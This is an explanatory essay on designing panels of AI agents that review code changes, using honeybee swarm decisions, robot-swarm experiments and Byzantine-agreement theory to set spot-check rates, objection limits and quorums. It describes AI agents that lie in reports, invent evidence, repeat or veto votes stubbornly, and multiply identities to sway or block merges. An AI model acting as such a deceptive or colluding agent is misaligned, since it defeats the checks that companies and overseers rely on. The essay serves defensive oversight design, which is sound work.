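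If 10% of reports are checked, and the checks catch half of the lies they examine but wrongly condemn 5% of the honest reports, the penalty has to be about 21 times the gain from lying, instead of 9 times, to deter it. Honest agents will also sometimes be penalized, which may drive good suppliers away. If checks condemn honest reports at the same rate as lies, no penalty can make honesty the better choice.

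There is usually a limit to the penalty as well. The worst a company can do to an outside supplier may be to end its contract. If checks are accurate and the largest possible penalty is *P*, the share of reports to check is

$$c > \frac{g}{g+P}$$

When the contract is worth 20 times what a lie would gain, checking 5% of reports is enough. But if an attacker would gain 1,000 from one bad merge and lose only an account worth 10, the company has to check 99% of reports. It makes sense to check every change to login or payment code and only a sample of the rest.

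Spot checks work better against repeated lies. If 5% of reports are checked, an agent that lies once has a 5% chance of being caught, while one that lies 45 times has a 90% chance of being caught at least once. The company should choose which reports to check only after the agents have submitted them, because an agent that knows which reports won't be checked can lie in those. As with peer scores, a penalty on a model whose training is finished works mainly by influencing its supplier.

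### When the checker is weaker or makes the same mistakes

A checker that can't solve a problem may not recognise the solution. In Lee and colleagues' first mathematics test, the GPT-3.5 agents read answers from four stronger agents in every round of SAC. The stronger agents were right about 80% of the time, but the GPT-3.5 agents' accuracy rose only from 26% to 34%. Under CP-WBFT, where they adopted more confident answers without judging them, it rose from 23% to 49%. A weak agent can therefore gain more by deferring to others than by judging their work, but an agent that defers won't catch another that lies confidently.

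A checker as capable as the reporting agent will still pass many bad reports if it tends to make the same mistakes. Suppose the agent and the checker each judge 70% of code changes correctly, and a report passes when the checker reaches the same verdict. If their errors are independent, about 16% of the reports that pass are wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the average in Kohli's panel, 23% are wrong. Without any check, 30% would be wrong, so the shared mistakes remove about half the benefit of checking.

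The company can make checking easier by asking for evidence along with the verdict. An agent that reports a bug can attach an input that makes the program fail, and even a weak checker can run the program on that input. This also reduces shared error, because the result depends much more on what the program does than on how either agent reads the code.

A "safe" report is harder to support, because no single test can show that a change has no bugs. The company can check the log to confirm that the agent ran the tests it described, and then have a different checker try to make the program fail. If the checker can't judge the result, it should be able to answer "can't tell" and pass the change to a person, because forcing it to answer yes or no would produce another unreliable report.

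## Resolving disagreement and limiting stubborn agents

Checking removes some bad reports, but the remaining agents may still disagree. If five of the nine code reviewers say "safe", four say "unsafe" and nobody can find a decisive test, the company needs a way to decide that doesn't favour whichever agent holds out longest. A swarm has the same problem when its scouts dance for a dozen sites. It drops the weak sites because each scout dances less every time she returns from her site, and because scouts from rival sites interrupt one another.

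### How support fades

Scouts can stop dancing for a site without first learning of a better one. Seeley tracked 27 scouts, from six swarms, that had danced for sites their swarm did not choose. Twenty-three of them stopped dancing before they had followed a dance for any other site.

*Sensory coding of nest site value in honeybee*, the study of the two unequal nest boxes on Appledore Island, measured the decline at an average of 17.2 dance circuits per return. Of the 51 scouts that danced, 24 danced on only one return, and none danced on more than six. After coming back without dancing, a scout made fewer than one further visit to her site on average, so she soon dropped out of the count of bees there too.

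This decline widens the gap between good and mediocre sites, because a dance that starts longer takes more returns to reach zero. On their first returns, scouts from the larger box averaged about 49 dance circuits and scouts from the smaller one about 20, a ratio of 2.5. Over all their returns, the ratio was 3.1.

The same study cites a model in which scouts never reduced their dancing. The simulated swarm decided faster but made more mistakes, because support a site had gained by luck did not fade.

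### Who stops whom

The *stop signal* is a buzz that lasts about a fifth of a second. A bee usually delivers it while butting her head against a dancer. The dancer rarely reacts at once, but repeated signals make her more likely to stop. When Seeley's group filmed 40 dancers on two swarms, 23 of them received 109 signals from 40 bees. Those 23 stopped an average of 36 seconds after the first signal.

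To find out who was signalling to whom, the group gave two more swarms, one at a time, a choice between two identical nest boxes. Observers painted scouts pink at one box and yellow at the other, then filmed their dances and followed each dancer with a microphone to record the signals she received. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 signals from scouts that had visited the other box and only 24 from scouts that had visited their own. The numbers of marked scouts could not explain such a large difference. The biologists published the results in December 2011 and called this pattern *cross-inhibition*.

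The pattern disappeared once a swarm had chosen. Dancers then received 185 signals from the other box's scouts and 210 from their own, roughly in proportion to the number of scouts from each box. Stopping every dance at that stage probably helps gather the scouts for the flight. In two other swarms, which had only one box to consider, 26% of dancers received signals before the decision, compared with 66% when there were two boxes.

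Because the boxes were identical, the experiment shows whom scouts interrupt but not whether they single out dances for worse sites. A stop signal indicates only that the sender has visited a different site. The evidence that stop signals end dances is also indirect, because the signals cluster towards the end of a dance but the researchers did not deliver any themselves.

### How inhibition breaks a tie

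The simulated scouts of List, Elsholtz and Seeley never interrupt one another. March-Pons and colleagues showed that their model therefore reaches a deadlock when two sites are equally good and equally easy to find. Adding stop signals gives the equation that Reina, Valentini and colleagues (2015), in *A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making*, proposed as a template for artificial agents:

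$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_u\,(\gamma_i + \rho_i x_i) \;-\; x_i\Bigl(\alpha_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \sigma_j x_j\Bigr)$$

Here *xᵢ* is the share of scouts committed to site *i*, and *xᵤ* is the share committed to none. The left side is the speed at which support for site *i* changes. Multiplying out the brackets on the right gives four kinds of term:

| Term | Process |
|---|---|
| *γᵢxᵤ* | Discovery: uncommitted scouts find site *i* by themselves |
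| *αᵢxᵢ* | Abandonment: supporters of site *i* give up by themselves |
| *ρᵢxᵤxᵢ* | Recruitment: supporters of site *i* win over uncommitted scouts |
| *σⱼxⱼxᵢ* | Cross-inhibition: supporters of site *j* make supporters of site *i* uncommitted |

In *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* (Reina, Bose and colleagues, 2018), the rates of discovery and recruitment are proportional to the quality of the site, *v*, and the rate of abandonment is proportional to 1/*v*.

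Suppose two sites are equally good, so all their rates are the same. Subtracting one site's equation from the other's gives the growth of any lead:

$$\frac{d(x_1-x_2)}{dt} = (\rho x_u - \alpha)(x_1 - x_2)$$

The inhibition terms have cancelled, because each interruption depends on one supporter from each side and so costs both sides equally. Inhibition breaks the tie indirectly, by keeping more scouts uncommitted. If there are enough of them for *ρxᵤ* to exceed *α*, the site with a small lead recruits faster than it loses supporters, and its lead grows. This requires inhibition stronger than

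$$\sigma^* = \frac{4\gamma\alpha\rho}{(\rho-\alpha)^2}$$

With *γ* and *ρ* equal to *v*, and *α* equal to 1/*v*, the threshold falls steeply as the sites improve:

| Quality of both sites | Inhibition needed to break the tie |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.9 |

A swarm whose inhibition is fixed at 2 would pick at random between two sites of quality 3 but stay split between two of quality 2. Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, point out that staying split can be the better outcome when both sites are poor. With the two sites of quality 2, about 19% of the scouts remain uncommitted and free to search. In one of their simulations, the deadlock lasted until the scouts discovered a better third site, which the swarm then chose. One theoretical proposal is that, if nothing better turns up, a swarm could gradually strengthen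 its inhibition until it settles for one of the poor sites before its food runs out. But with stronger inhibition, two sites have to differ more in quality before the swarm can reliably tell which is better.

Breaking ties at random makes sense for a swarm because it loses nothing by choosing either of two equally good cavities. It also makes sense for a software company whose agents are split between two fixes for a bug when both fixes work. But if the agents are split over whether a change is safe, one side is wrong, and a random choice is as likely to pick that side as the other. The company does better to leave the change unmerged and look for more evidence.

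### What a stubborn agent can do

Both of the bees' methods rely on scouts that tire and have no reason to suppress support for a good site, but an AI agent may not tire and may have a reason to suppress such support.

A scout from the larger box who starts with 49 circuits and dances 17.2 fewer on each return produces about 95 circuits before she stops. If a scout from the smaller box danced 20 circuits on every return, her total would pass that of the first scout on the fifth. An AI agent can repeat its verdict in this way for as long as the discussion lasts.

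Silencing others is even more effective. Suppose eight honest agents are each right 70% of the time, independently, and a ninth always votes for the wrong answer. The ninth can also object to votes for the right answer, and each objection cancels one vote without anybody checking it:

| Objections the ninth agent can make | Right answer wins | Tie | Wrong answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.6% | 0% | 19.4% |
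| 1 | 55.2% | 25.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 55.2% | 0% | 44.8% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 29.6% | 44.8% |

An unchecked objection is therefore worth as much as an extra vote.

### Stubborn minorities in robot swarms

In early work on stubborn members in swarms of simple robots, engineers compared two rules for a robot that receives a message from a neighbour with a different opinion. Under direct switching, the robot adopts the neighbour's opinion. Under cross-inhibition, it becomes undecided and adopts the next opinion it receives.

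Reina, Zakir and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-inhibition leads to group consensus despite the presence of strongly opinionated minorities*, gave 100 small robots a choice between two equal options, red and blue. Some robots were stubborn, meaning they broadcast one colour and ignored all messages, and each colour always had the same number of them. With 20 stubborn robots, the swarm did not reach agreement within an hour under direct switching, but it agreed quickly and stayed in agreement under cross-inhibition. Four stubborn robots were enough to make agreement unstable under direct switching. With 30, the swarm using cross-inhibition also switched colours more than once. In the equations for a very large swarm, cross-inhibition fails completely when more than 40% of the members are stubborn.

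Even splits are a mild test because the two stubborn groups partly offset each other. An attacker would put all of its agents on one side. The same equations then give a limit of about 13%, above which a majority for an equally good alternative can't last. If the alternative is twice as good, the limit rises to about 30%. These equations can't predict how a panel as small as nine will behave, but they suggest that a company shouldn't rely on the 40% figure when it expects an attack.

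Antonic, Zakir and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Robustness of Heterogeneous Decision-Makers*, found that robots which pool many neighbours' opinions at each step are normally faster and more resistant to stubborn members than robots which read one opinion at a time. Zakir, Dorigo and Reina (2024) studied communication errors using 100 simulated robots and 50 real ones, and concluded that some miscommunication can make a swarm using cross-inhibition more accurate.

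Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2025), in *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*, showed that stubborn robots, corrupted messages and robots acting on their own sensor readings have equivalent effects on the average behaviour of a large swarm. When there is little of any of these disturbances, a swarm using cross-inhibition can get stuck in agreement on the worse option. A moderate amount makes that agreement unstable but leaves agreement on the better option intact. Further disturbance only shrinks the majority.

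This improvement does not justify tolerating false reports. In the 2022 study, the stubborn robots were evenly split. In the later experiments that showed the improvement most clearly, the disturbance came from sensor readings that favoured the better option, whereas an attacker would send messages favouring the worse one.

Zakir and colleagues also tested disturbances that favoured the worse option. Cross-inhibition still produced a clear majority faster than direct switching did, but the majority was sometimes for the wrong option. Without any disturbance, direct switching was typically more accurate.

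A group can also keep agreeing after the facts that justified its agreement have changed. Bidari, Peleg and Kilpatrick (2019), in *Social inhibition maintains adaptivity and consensus of honeybees foraging in dynamic environments*, modelled a colony choosing between two feeders that periodically swapped quality. When stop signals between the groups foraging at each feeder were strong, the colony could stay at the feeder that had become worse, because the larger group kept silencing the bees that had found the better one.

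### Rules for a panel of AI agents

In a long code review with a shared record, a company could let each endorsement expire after a set time, or as soon as somebody edits the code, unless new evidence supports it. Repeating the old argument wouldn't count. The rule would match the bees most closely if a different agent had to inspect the code itself and renew the endorsement, because a single scout can't keep a site in contention by herself.

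Expiry must not apply to decisive evidence. An input that crashes the program will still crash it tomorrow if the code is the same, and an honest agent that has to produce new evidence each hour may start to invent it. Expiry is also unnecessary when each of the nine agents submits one sealed report and the script counts them immediately.

Objections need a checkable reason. A honeybee's stop signal carries no reason, but this does little harm because the bees will all live in the chosen site. An AI agent's objection should cancel a vote only if it includes an input that makes the program fail and another agent has reproduced the failure. A well-written explanation isn't enough, since the deceptive agents in Wolf and colleagues' experiments could invent evidence.

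In *Non-linear inhibitory responses enhance performance in collective decision-making*, March-Pons, Pastor-Satorras and Miguel simulated a rule under which stop signals had little effect until about a third of the swarm was sending them. With two sites of quality 9 and 10, the swarm agreed faster and left fewer holdouts, but it chose the better site less often, because the rule favours whichever site first gains enough supporters, regardless of quality. A company would be using a similar rule if it ignored objections until several agents shared them. That suits a choice between two adequate fixes, but in a safety review the one agent that ran the failing input may be the only one that is right.

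Failed objections need a limit too, because each one uses up a check and delays the decision. If an agent may have only one objection open at a time and loses the right to object after two failures, it can waste at most two checks per review, while an agent that keeps finding real bugs can go on reporting them. The company should apply the limit to each supplier as a whole, or an attacker could get round it by adding agents. An agent that has reached the limit should still be able to send a finding to a person, in case the finding is correct.

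Cross-inhibition also suggests that an agent reading a conflicting report could mark itself undecided and inspect the code again, without adopting the other verdict. Robots follow such a rule exactly, because it is programmed into them in a few lines. A language model may mark itself undecided and still drift towards the majority, as the agents in Hao and colleagues' experiments mostly did.

Letting agents talk for longer is unlikely to help. *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026) varied the length of discussion among robots controlled by language models from one round to 20. Accuracy changed during the first few rounds and then largely levelled off. Neither larger teams nor weighting votes by confidence helped consistently. These teams would therefore have lost little accuracy under a limit on rounds, which also restricts an agent that tries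 to win by repetition.

The evidence from language models is thus strongest for limiting discussion and for checking what a report contains, as Lee and colleagues' agents did when they solved each problem before scoring the answers. The studies of fading support and cross-inhibition used bees, equations and robots that exchange one-word opinions. Before adopting a rule that makes support expire or limits objections, a company should add a misleading agent to its panel and run the same questions, with answers it already knows, with and without each rule. It should record how often the panel is wrong and how often it fails to decide, because a rule that restrains a stubborn agent may also silence an honest one.

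## Setting the quorum

By this stage the company has collected sealed reports, checked them and dealt with objections. It still has to decide how many of the nine agents must answer "safe" before the script merges a change. Five is a bare majority. A higher number lets fewer unsafe changes through, but it holds up more safe ones and lets a smaller group of agents block any change.

### How a swarm knows it has decided

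A swarm usually flies only after all its dancers favour one site, so biologists long supposed that the scouts wait for consensus. Seeley and Visscher (2003), in *Choosing a home*, tested this against the idea that scouts respond to the number of bees at a site. They offered two identical nest boxes to four swarms, one swarm at a time. Each box had a glass wall facing into a dark hut, so an observer could count the scouts inside the box as well as outside it. At the swarm, they filmed the dances and recorded *piping*, a high-pitched signal scouts make to prompt the other bees to warm up their flight muscles. Piping starts about an hour before takeoff.

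Each time piping started, at least 10 to 15 scouts were at one of the boxes. Agreement among the dancers was not necessary, since piping in the third swarm started twice while the dances were almost evenly divided between the boxes. Agreement was not sufficient either, since the fourth swarm danced almost entirely for one box, yet its piping stopped twice when the number of scouts there fell to about 10, and resumed when the number recovered to 20 or more.

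These observations show only that piping and a crowd at the box go together. In a later experiment, described in American Scientist, Seeley and his colleagues kept the crowd from forming by placing five identical boxes close together. Four swarms took off an average of 442 minutes after finding the five boxes, compared with 196 minutes when they found a single box. In the trial whose records the article shows, no box ever had more than 10 scouts.

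A panel can lose time in the same way. Suppose nine agents each propose a fix for a bug, and six of the fixes differ only in variable names. No fix will reach a quorum of five unless the script first groups the equivalent ones.

Acting before everyone agrees also has risks. On its second day, the third swarm took off while scouts were still dancing for both boxes. It split in the air, and the larger part travelled about 40 metres before it stopped. The bees gathered again and flew to one of the boxes about an hour later. Martin Lindauer, who discovered nest-site dances in the 1950s, saw two swarms split like this, and one of them lost its queen.

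Such failures are rare because warming up gives the dancers time to agree. Reaching the quorum starts preparations that the swarm can still call off, as the fourth swarm did twice. A company could likewise release a change to 1% of its users once enough agents endorse it, and to everyone a day later if nothing has failed. This wouldn't help with a change that deletes customers' files.

### Counting visitors instead of dances

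The bee that danced 162 circuits would have added 162 to a count of dance circuits, but only one to a count of bees at the nest box, and only while she was there. She can't be at two boxes at once, and she has to fly to a site before she can count towards its quorum. Scouts spend most of their time back at the swarm, so 15 bees at a box at any moment means that roughly 150 are visiting it, and a single enthusiastic bee can hardly change that number.

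The count includes newcomers who will go on to reject the site, so it is an imperfect measure of approval. But it is much harder to inflate than a count of dances. A panel could do the equivalent by counting each agent once, however many messages it sends, and only if the log shows that it inspected the code. The comparison is inexact because a company can copy an AI agent, which is impossible with a bee.

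### Speed against accuracy

In 2006 Kevin Passino, an engineer, and Seeley published a simulation in which they varied the quorum but changed nothing else about the scouts' behaviour. American Scientist reports that a low quorum led to fast but often wrong decisions, while a high one made decisions slower and more accurate. A quorum of 15 to 20 bees balanced speed and accuracy well, close to the 10 to 20 observed in real swarms.

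That balance reflects the risks a swarm faces. While it waits, rain can soak it and the bees use up the sugar solution they carry. A software company faces different risks, so 15 scouts out of several hundred is no guide to how many of the company's nine agents should agree.

A swarm with a high quorum can keep recruiting scouts until it reaches the number, but a panel of nine agents that each submit one sealed report can't add votes, so a higher quorum leaves more changes undecided. A swarm can also reach its quorum at two sites at once, whereas nine agents with one vote each can't produce five votes for both "safe" and "unsafe".

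### Five, six, seven or eight out of nine

Suppose the honest agents are each right 70% of the time, independently, and the claim is that a change is safe. Any liars reject the claim when it is true and endorse it when it is false:

| Quorum | True claim passes, no liars | False claim passes, no liars | True claim passes, two liars | False claim passes, two liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.1% | 9.9% | 64.7% | 35.3% |
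| 6 | 73.0% | 2.5% | 32.9% | 12.6% |
| 7 | 46.3% | 0.4% | 8.2% | 2.9% |
| 8 | 19.6% | 0.04% | 0% | 0.4% |

With two liars, a quorum of five is again less reliable than one honest agent. A quorum of seven keeps out most false claims but lets through only one true claim in twelve. Three liars could block every change by withholding their votes.

More accurate agents ease the trade-off. If all nine are honest and right 90% of the time, a quorum of seven passes 94.7% of true claims and about three in every million false ones. The second figure is unrealistically low because it assumes the agents' errors are independent.

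A higher quorum rejects far fewer safe changes when agents lean towards approval. In the first section's example, where each agent passed 95% of safe changes and 55% of unsafe ones, a simple majority passes 62% of the unsafe changes. A quorum of eight passes only 4% of them and still passes 93% of the safe ones. This is another reason to measure the two kinds of error separately.

### When no trusted script does the counting

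So far, each agent has sent a single report to one script. If agents from several companies each keep their own tally instead, a faulty agent can report "safe" to some and "unsafe" to others. In 1982, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease called this the *Byzantine generals problem*. In their example, generals surrounding a city have to agree by messenger whether to attack, and some of them may be traitors.

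Three generals can't cope with even one traitor. Suppose a treacherous commander orders the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat. The second truthfully tells the first that he was ordered to retreat. The first lieutenant would have received the same messages if the commander were loyal and the second lieutenant were lying. In that case he ought to obey the commander, and since he can't tell the two cases apart, he attacks. The second lieutenant reasons the same way and retreats.

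Anand and Pappas (2026) state the general result in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*. When every agent can message every other and messages arrive on time, the honest agents can be sure of agreeing despite *f* faulty ones only if there are at least 3*f* + 1 agents in total. A group of nine can therefore tolerate two faulty agents but needs a tenth member to tolerate three.

A simple voting rule shows where the number comes from. Let each of *n* agents act once it has received *q* matching votes. The faulty agents may stay silent, so *q* can't be more than *n* − *f*. Two honest agents must also never act on opposite decisions, so any two groups of *q* voters have to share at least one honest agent, who votes the same way to everyone. Two such groups share at least 2*q* − *n* agents, and *f* of those may be faulty. Together the two conditions are

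$$\frac{n+f+1}{2} \le q \le n-f, \qquad\text{which requires}\qquad n \ge 3f+1$$

With nine agents, two of them faulty, *q* has to be six or seven. If the quorum were five, two groups might share only one agent, and that agent could be faulty.

The limit applies when agents can misquote one another. If agents sign their messages with signatures that nobody can forge, the first lieutenant can ask to see the second's signed order and check whether the commander sent them different orders. Lamport and his colleagues showed that loyal generals can then agree on an order however many traitors there are. A script that everyone trusts is a simpler solution, but an attacker who takes it over controls every decision.

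The theorem guarantees that honest agents end up with the same answer, but not that the answer is correct, since they may all have misread the same function. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, give the example of an agent that has to free up disk space. It misunderstands the name of a folder called "active" and decides to delete the database's only usable backups. A classical agreement protocol would carry out the deletion on every machine. Counting honest mistakes as faults doesn't solve this, because the theorem allows at most two faults among nine agents. If each agent is wrong 30% of the time, three or more are wrong in 54% of cases.

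### Whether language models can agree

Although the theorem shows that a suitable procedure exists, language models may not follow one when they simply talk. Berdoz and colleagues ran 600 games without any bad agents, in groups of 4, 8 or 16. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50, and the group had 50 rounds to settle on one of those numbers. The agents had no preference about which one they chose. Only 41.6% of games ended in valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B, and it fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 to 33.3% in groups of 16.

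When Berdoz and colleagues added one to four bad agents to eight honest ones, most games stalled until time ran out, and the honest agents rarely settled on an invalid number. The stopping rule contributed to the stalling because a game ended early only if two thirds of all agents voted to stop. With four bad agents in a group of twelve, every honest agent had to vote for it. The bad agents were also weaker than the theorem allows, because they had to send everyone the same message.

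A fixed rule can help models agree when they fail to do so on their own. Anand and Pappas gave a similar task to 15 honest agents running on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, and added bad agents that proposed extreme numbers. The honest agents often failed to agree even when there were few enough bad agents for the theorem to guarantee a solution. In one set of ten trials with two bad agents, the honest ones agreed once. They agreed in all ten when a program removed the two highest and two lowest proposals before the models saw them. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that this filter would be less effective against an attacker that proposed moderate numbers. The task also had no right answer, so the trials didn't test whether the filter would discard a correct proposal by mistake.

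Stronger models agree far more readily. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, had 36 copies of a model choose between red and blue. Every copy earned something if all chose the same colour within 50 rounds, but half earned more for red and half for blue. Each saw only its neighbours' choices. ChatGPT 5.6-sol reached agreement in 129 of 180 games. Six open models, tested in the same six set-ups, together reached it in 2 of 1,080.

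The layout of the network still mattered. Agents running ChatGPT 5.6-sol reached agreement in all 30 games when a few agents had many connections and neighbours could exchange messages. When the agents sat in nine tight clusters of four, they reached agreement in 18 of 30 games with messages and in none without. Agents had settled on the colour most of their neighbours had chosen and had no reason to switch.

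Agreement also depends on the model when there is little to discuss. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents built on seven models faced 8,511 conflicts, mostly between two agents competing for the same goal. With five of the models, the agents agreed in the first round more than 90% of the time.

Neither of these last two experiments included saboteurs, so how well the newest models agree when one is present is unknown. Jones and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's results largely to its readiness to follow the majority and give up its own preference. That readiness is useful for choosing a colour, but it may harm a panel that is meant to find the truth, such as a code review where one agent has found the bug.

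### One party with many agents

A quorum works only if nobody can vote twice. If a company lets any agent register and submit reports, and merges a change after seven endorsements, an attacker needs only seven copies of one agent. Requiring two thirds of all votes is little better, since 18 copies would reach that threshold against nine honest agents. Computer scientists call this use of false identities a *Sybil attack*. Berdoz and colleagues excluded forged identities from their tests, so their results don't cover such attacks.

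Duplicate agents are an extreme case of a small effective panel size, and they do harm even when every agent is honest. Suppose the nine agents are three copies each of three models, and copies always give the same answer. A quorum of seven then requires all three models to agree. It passes 34.3% of true claims and 2.7% of false ones, compared with 46.3% and 0.4% for nine independent agents. If all nine are copies of one model, every quorum from one to nine passes 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones.

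He and Yu compared mixed panels of AI reviewers with panels of copies of one model on simulated changes to servers, databases and access rights. Panels had two, four or seven reviewers, depending on how much harm the change could do. In 600 trials with unsafe changes, an agent reviewing its own proposals approved 18.5%, panels of copies approved 21.0%, and mixed panels approved 0.3%, or about two trials.

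Duplication doesn't explain that whole difference, because the uniform panels used a compact model while the mixed ones could also draw on larger models. Unsafe approvals rose to 14.8% when their instructions gave the reviewers generic roles instead of specialised ones such as security auditor or database administrator. He and Yu wrote the scenarios themselves from templates, so the rates could be quite different on a real company's changes.

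Their system defends against impostors. Each approved reviewer signs its vote with its own key, and the vote applies only to one exact version of the change. Before carrying out a change, a separate program recalculates which reviewers should have judged it and rejects votes from any others. An attacker who controls the aggregator therefore can't substitute friendlier reviewers.

A signature proves only which key signed a vote. One owner could register several suppliers, so the company also has to check who owns them and give each owner a single vote. Drawing the panel at random from a large pool helps only if the attacker controls a small share of the pool. An attacker who controls 30% of it will get at least seven of the nine seats in only 0.4% of draws, but will get at least three, enough to block a quorum of seven, in 54%.

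### Choosing the number from the costs

Let *F* be the cost of merging an unsafe change, and *D* the cost of holding a change for a person to review, including the delay. If the reviewer always gets it right, merging without review is cheaper whenever the chance that the change is unsafe is below *D*/*F*. For *n* independent agents that are each right with probability *p*, and a share *π* of changes that are safe, the odds that a change with *k* "safe" reports really is safe are

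$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{2k-n}$$

The quorum should be the smallest *k* for which these odds are greater than *F*/*D* − 1. With nine agents, *p* at 0.7 and half of all changes safe, this gives:

| "Safe" reports | Chance that the change is unsafe | Merge if a bad merge costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 3.3 reviews |
| 6 | 7.3% | 14 reviews |
| 7 | 1.4% | 70 reviews |
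| 8 | 0.26% | 378 reviews |

If a bad merge costs as much as 50 reviews, the quorum should be seven. If 90% of changes were safe, six would be enough. But an attacker chooses what to submit, so the company shouldn't rely on a high average safety rate to lower the quorum for changes from a source it doesn't trust.

The quorum has to be larger if some agents lie. If *f* of the agents would endorse anything, the exponent becomes 2*k* − *n* − *f*, so with two such agents, eight reports give the assurance that seven would otherwise give. But two agents that refuse to endorse anything can block a quorum of eight. No quorum for nine agents of this quality protects fully against both, so the company has to decide whether it is more worried about a bad merge or a standstill.

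The formula is only a starting point, because real agents share errors. A company can set the number from its own records:

1. Run the panel on past changes with known outcomes, and record what share turned out to be unsafe at each number of "safe" reports.
2. Estimate *F* and *D* separately for different kinds of change. A fault in the payment system costs far more than one on a help page.
3. For each kind, choose the smallest number from which the share of unsafe changes stays below *D*/*F*. Where there are few records, use the upper end of the confidence interval instead of the observed share.
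4. Repeat the test with as many planted liars as the panel is meant to withstand. Have them endorse everything in one run and reject everything in another.
5. Work out how many changes would go to people each day, and whether they have time to review them.

The last step may rule out a quorum that otherwise looks ideal. If the agents are honest and right 70% of the time, half of all changes are safe, and the quorum is seven, then 77 of every 100 changes would go to a person. In that case, the company should look for better agents before it considers lowering the quorum.

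He and Yu's way of rating risk would suit the second step. Their score depends on the worst of several dangers rather than their average, so a deletion that nobody can undo counts as high risk even if the data is not sensitive. Adding reviewers took little time in their tests. The median time was 1.45 seconds with two reviewers and 4.12 seconds with seven, the number used for the highest-risk changes. For a panel like this, most of the delay comes from waiting for people.

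### When no quorum forms

The company has to decide in advance what happens to a change that falls short of the quorum. Most such changes should stay unmerged, because the existing code at least has a known record. But it may be right to merge a patch that closes a hole attackers are already using, since waiting would be more dangerous.

Before the script calls in a person, it can allow one more round for new evidence, such as a test that would settle the point in dispute. It shouldn't simply repeat the vote. An unsafe change has a 9.9% chance of passing a quorum of five, but if it gets three independent votes, its chance of passing at least once is 27%. A developer who resubmits a rejected change with a trivial edit gets the same advantage, so the script should treat the resubmission as the same change and keep the earlier votes.

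The quorum also shouldn't fall as a deadline approaches. An attacker who controls three agents could delay a change while the quorum is seven, wait for it to drop to five, and then get the change approved with mistaken endorsements from two honest agents. If too few suitable agents are available, the company shouldn't fill the empty seats with unsuitable ones. He and Yu's system rejects the change or passes it to a higher authority when it can't assemble a varied enough panel.

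Human reviewers are the last resort, but they can fail too. He and Yu warn that reviewers who see dozens of harmless requests an hour start to approve them carelessly. An attacker could exploit this by blocking many safe changes and slipping an unsafe one into the backlog. The company should limit how many changes each person reviews and let the rest wait. It should also investigate any sudden rise in undecided changes, first checking whether the same few agents are causing it.
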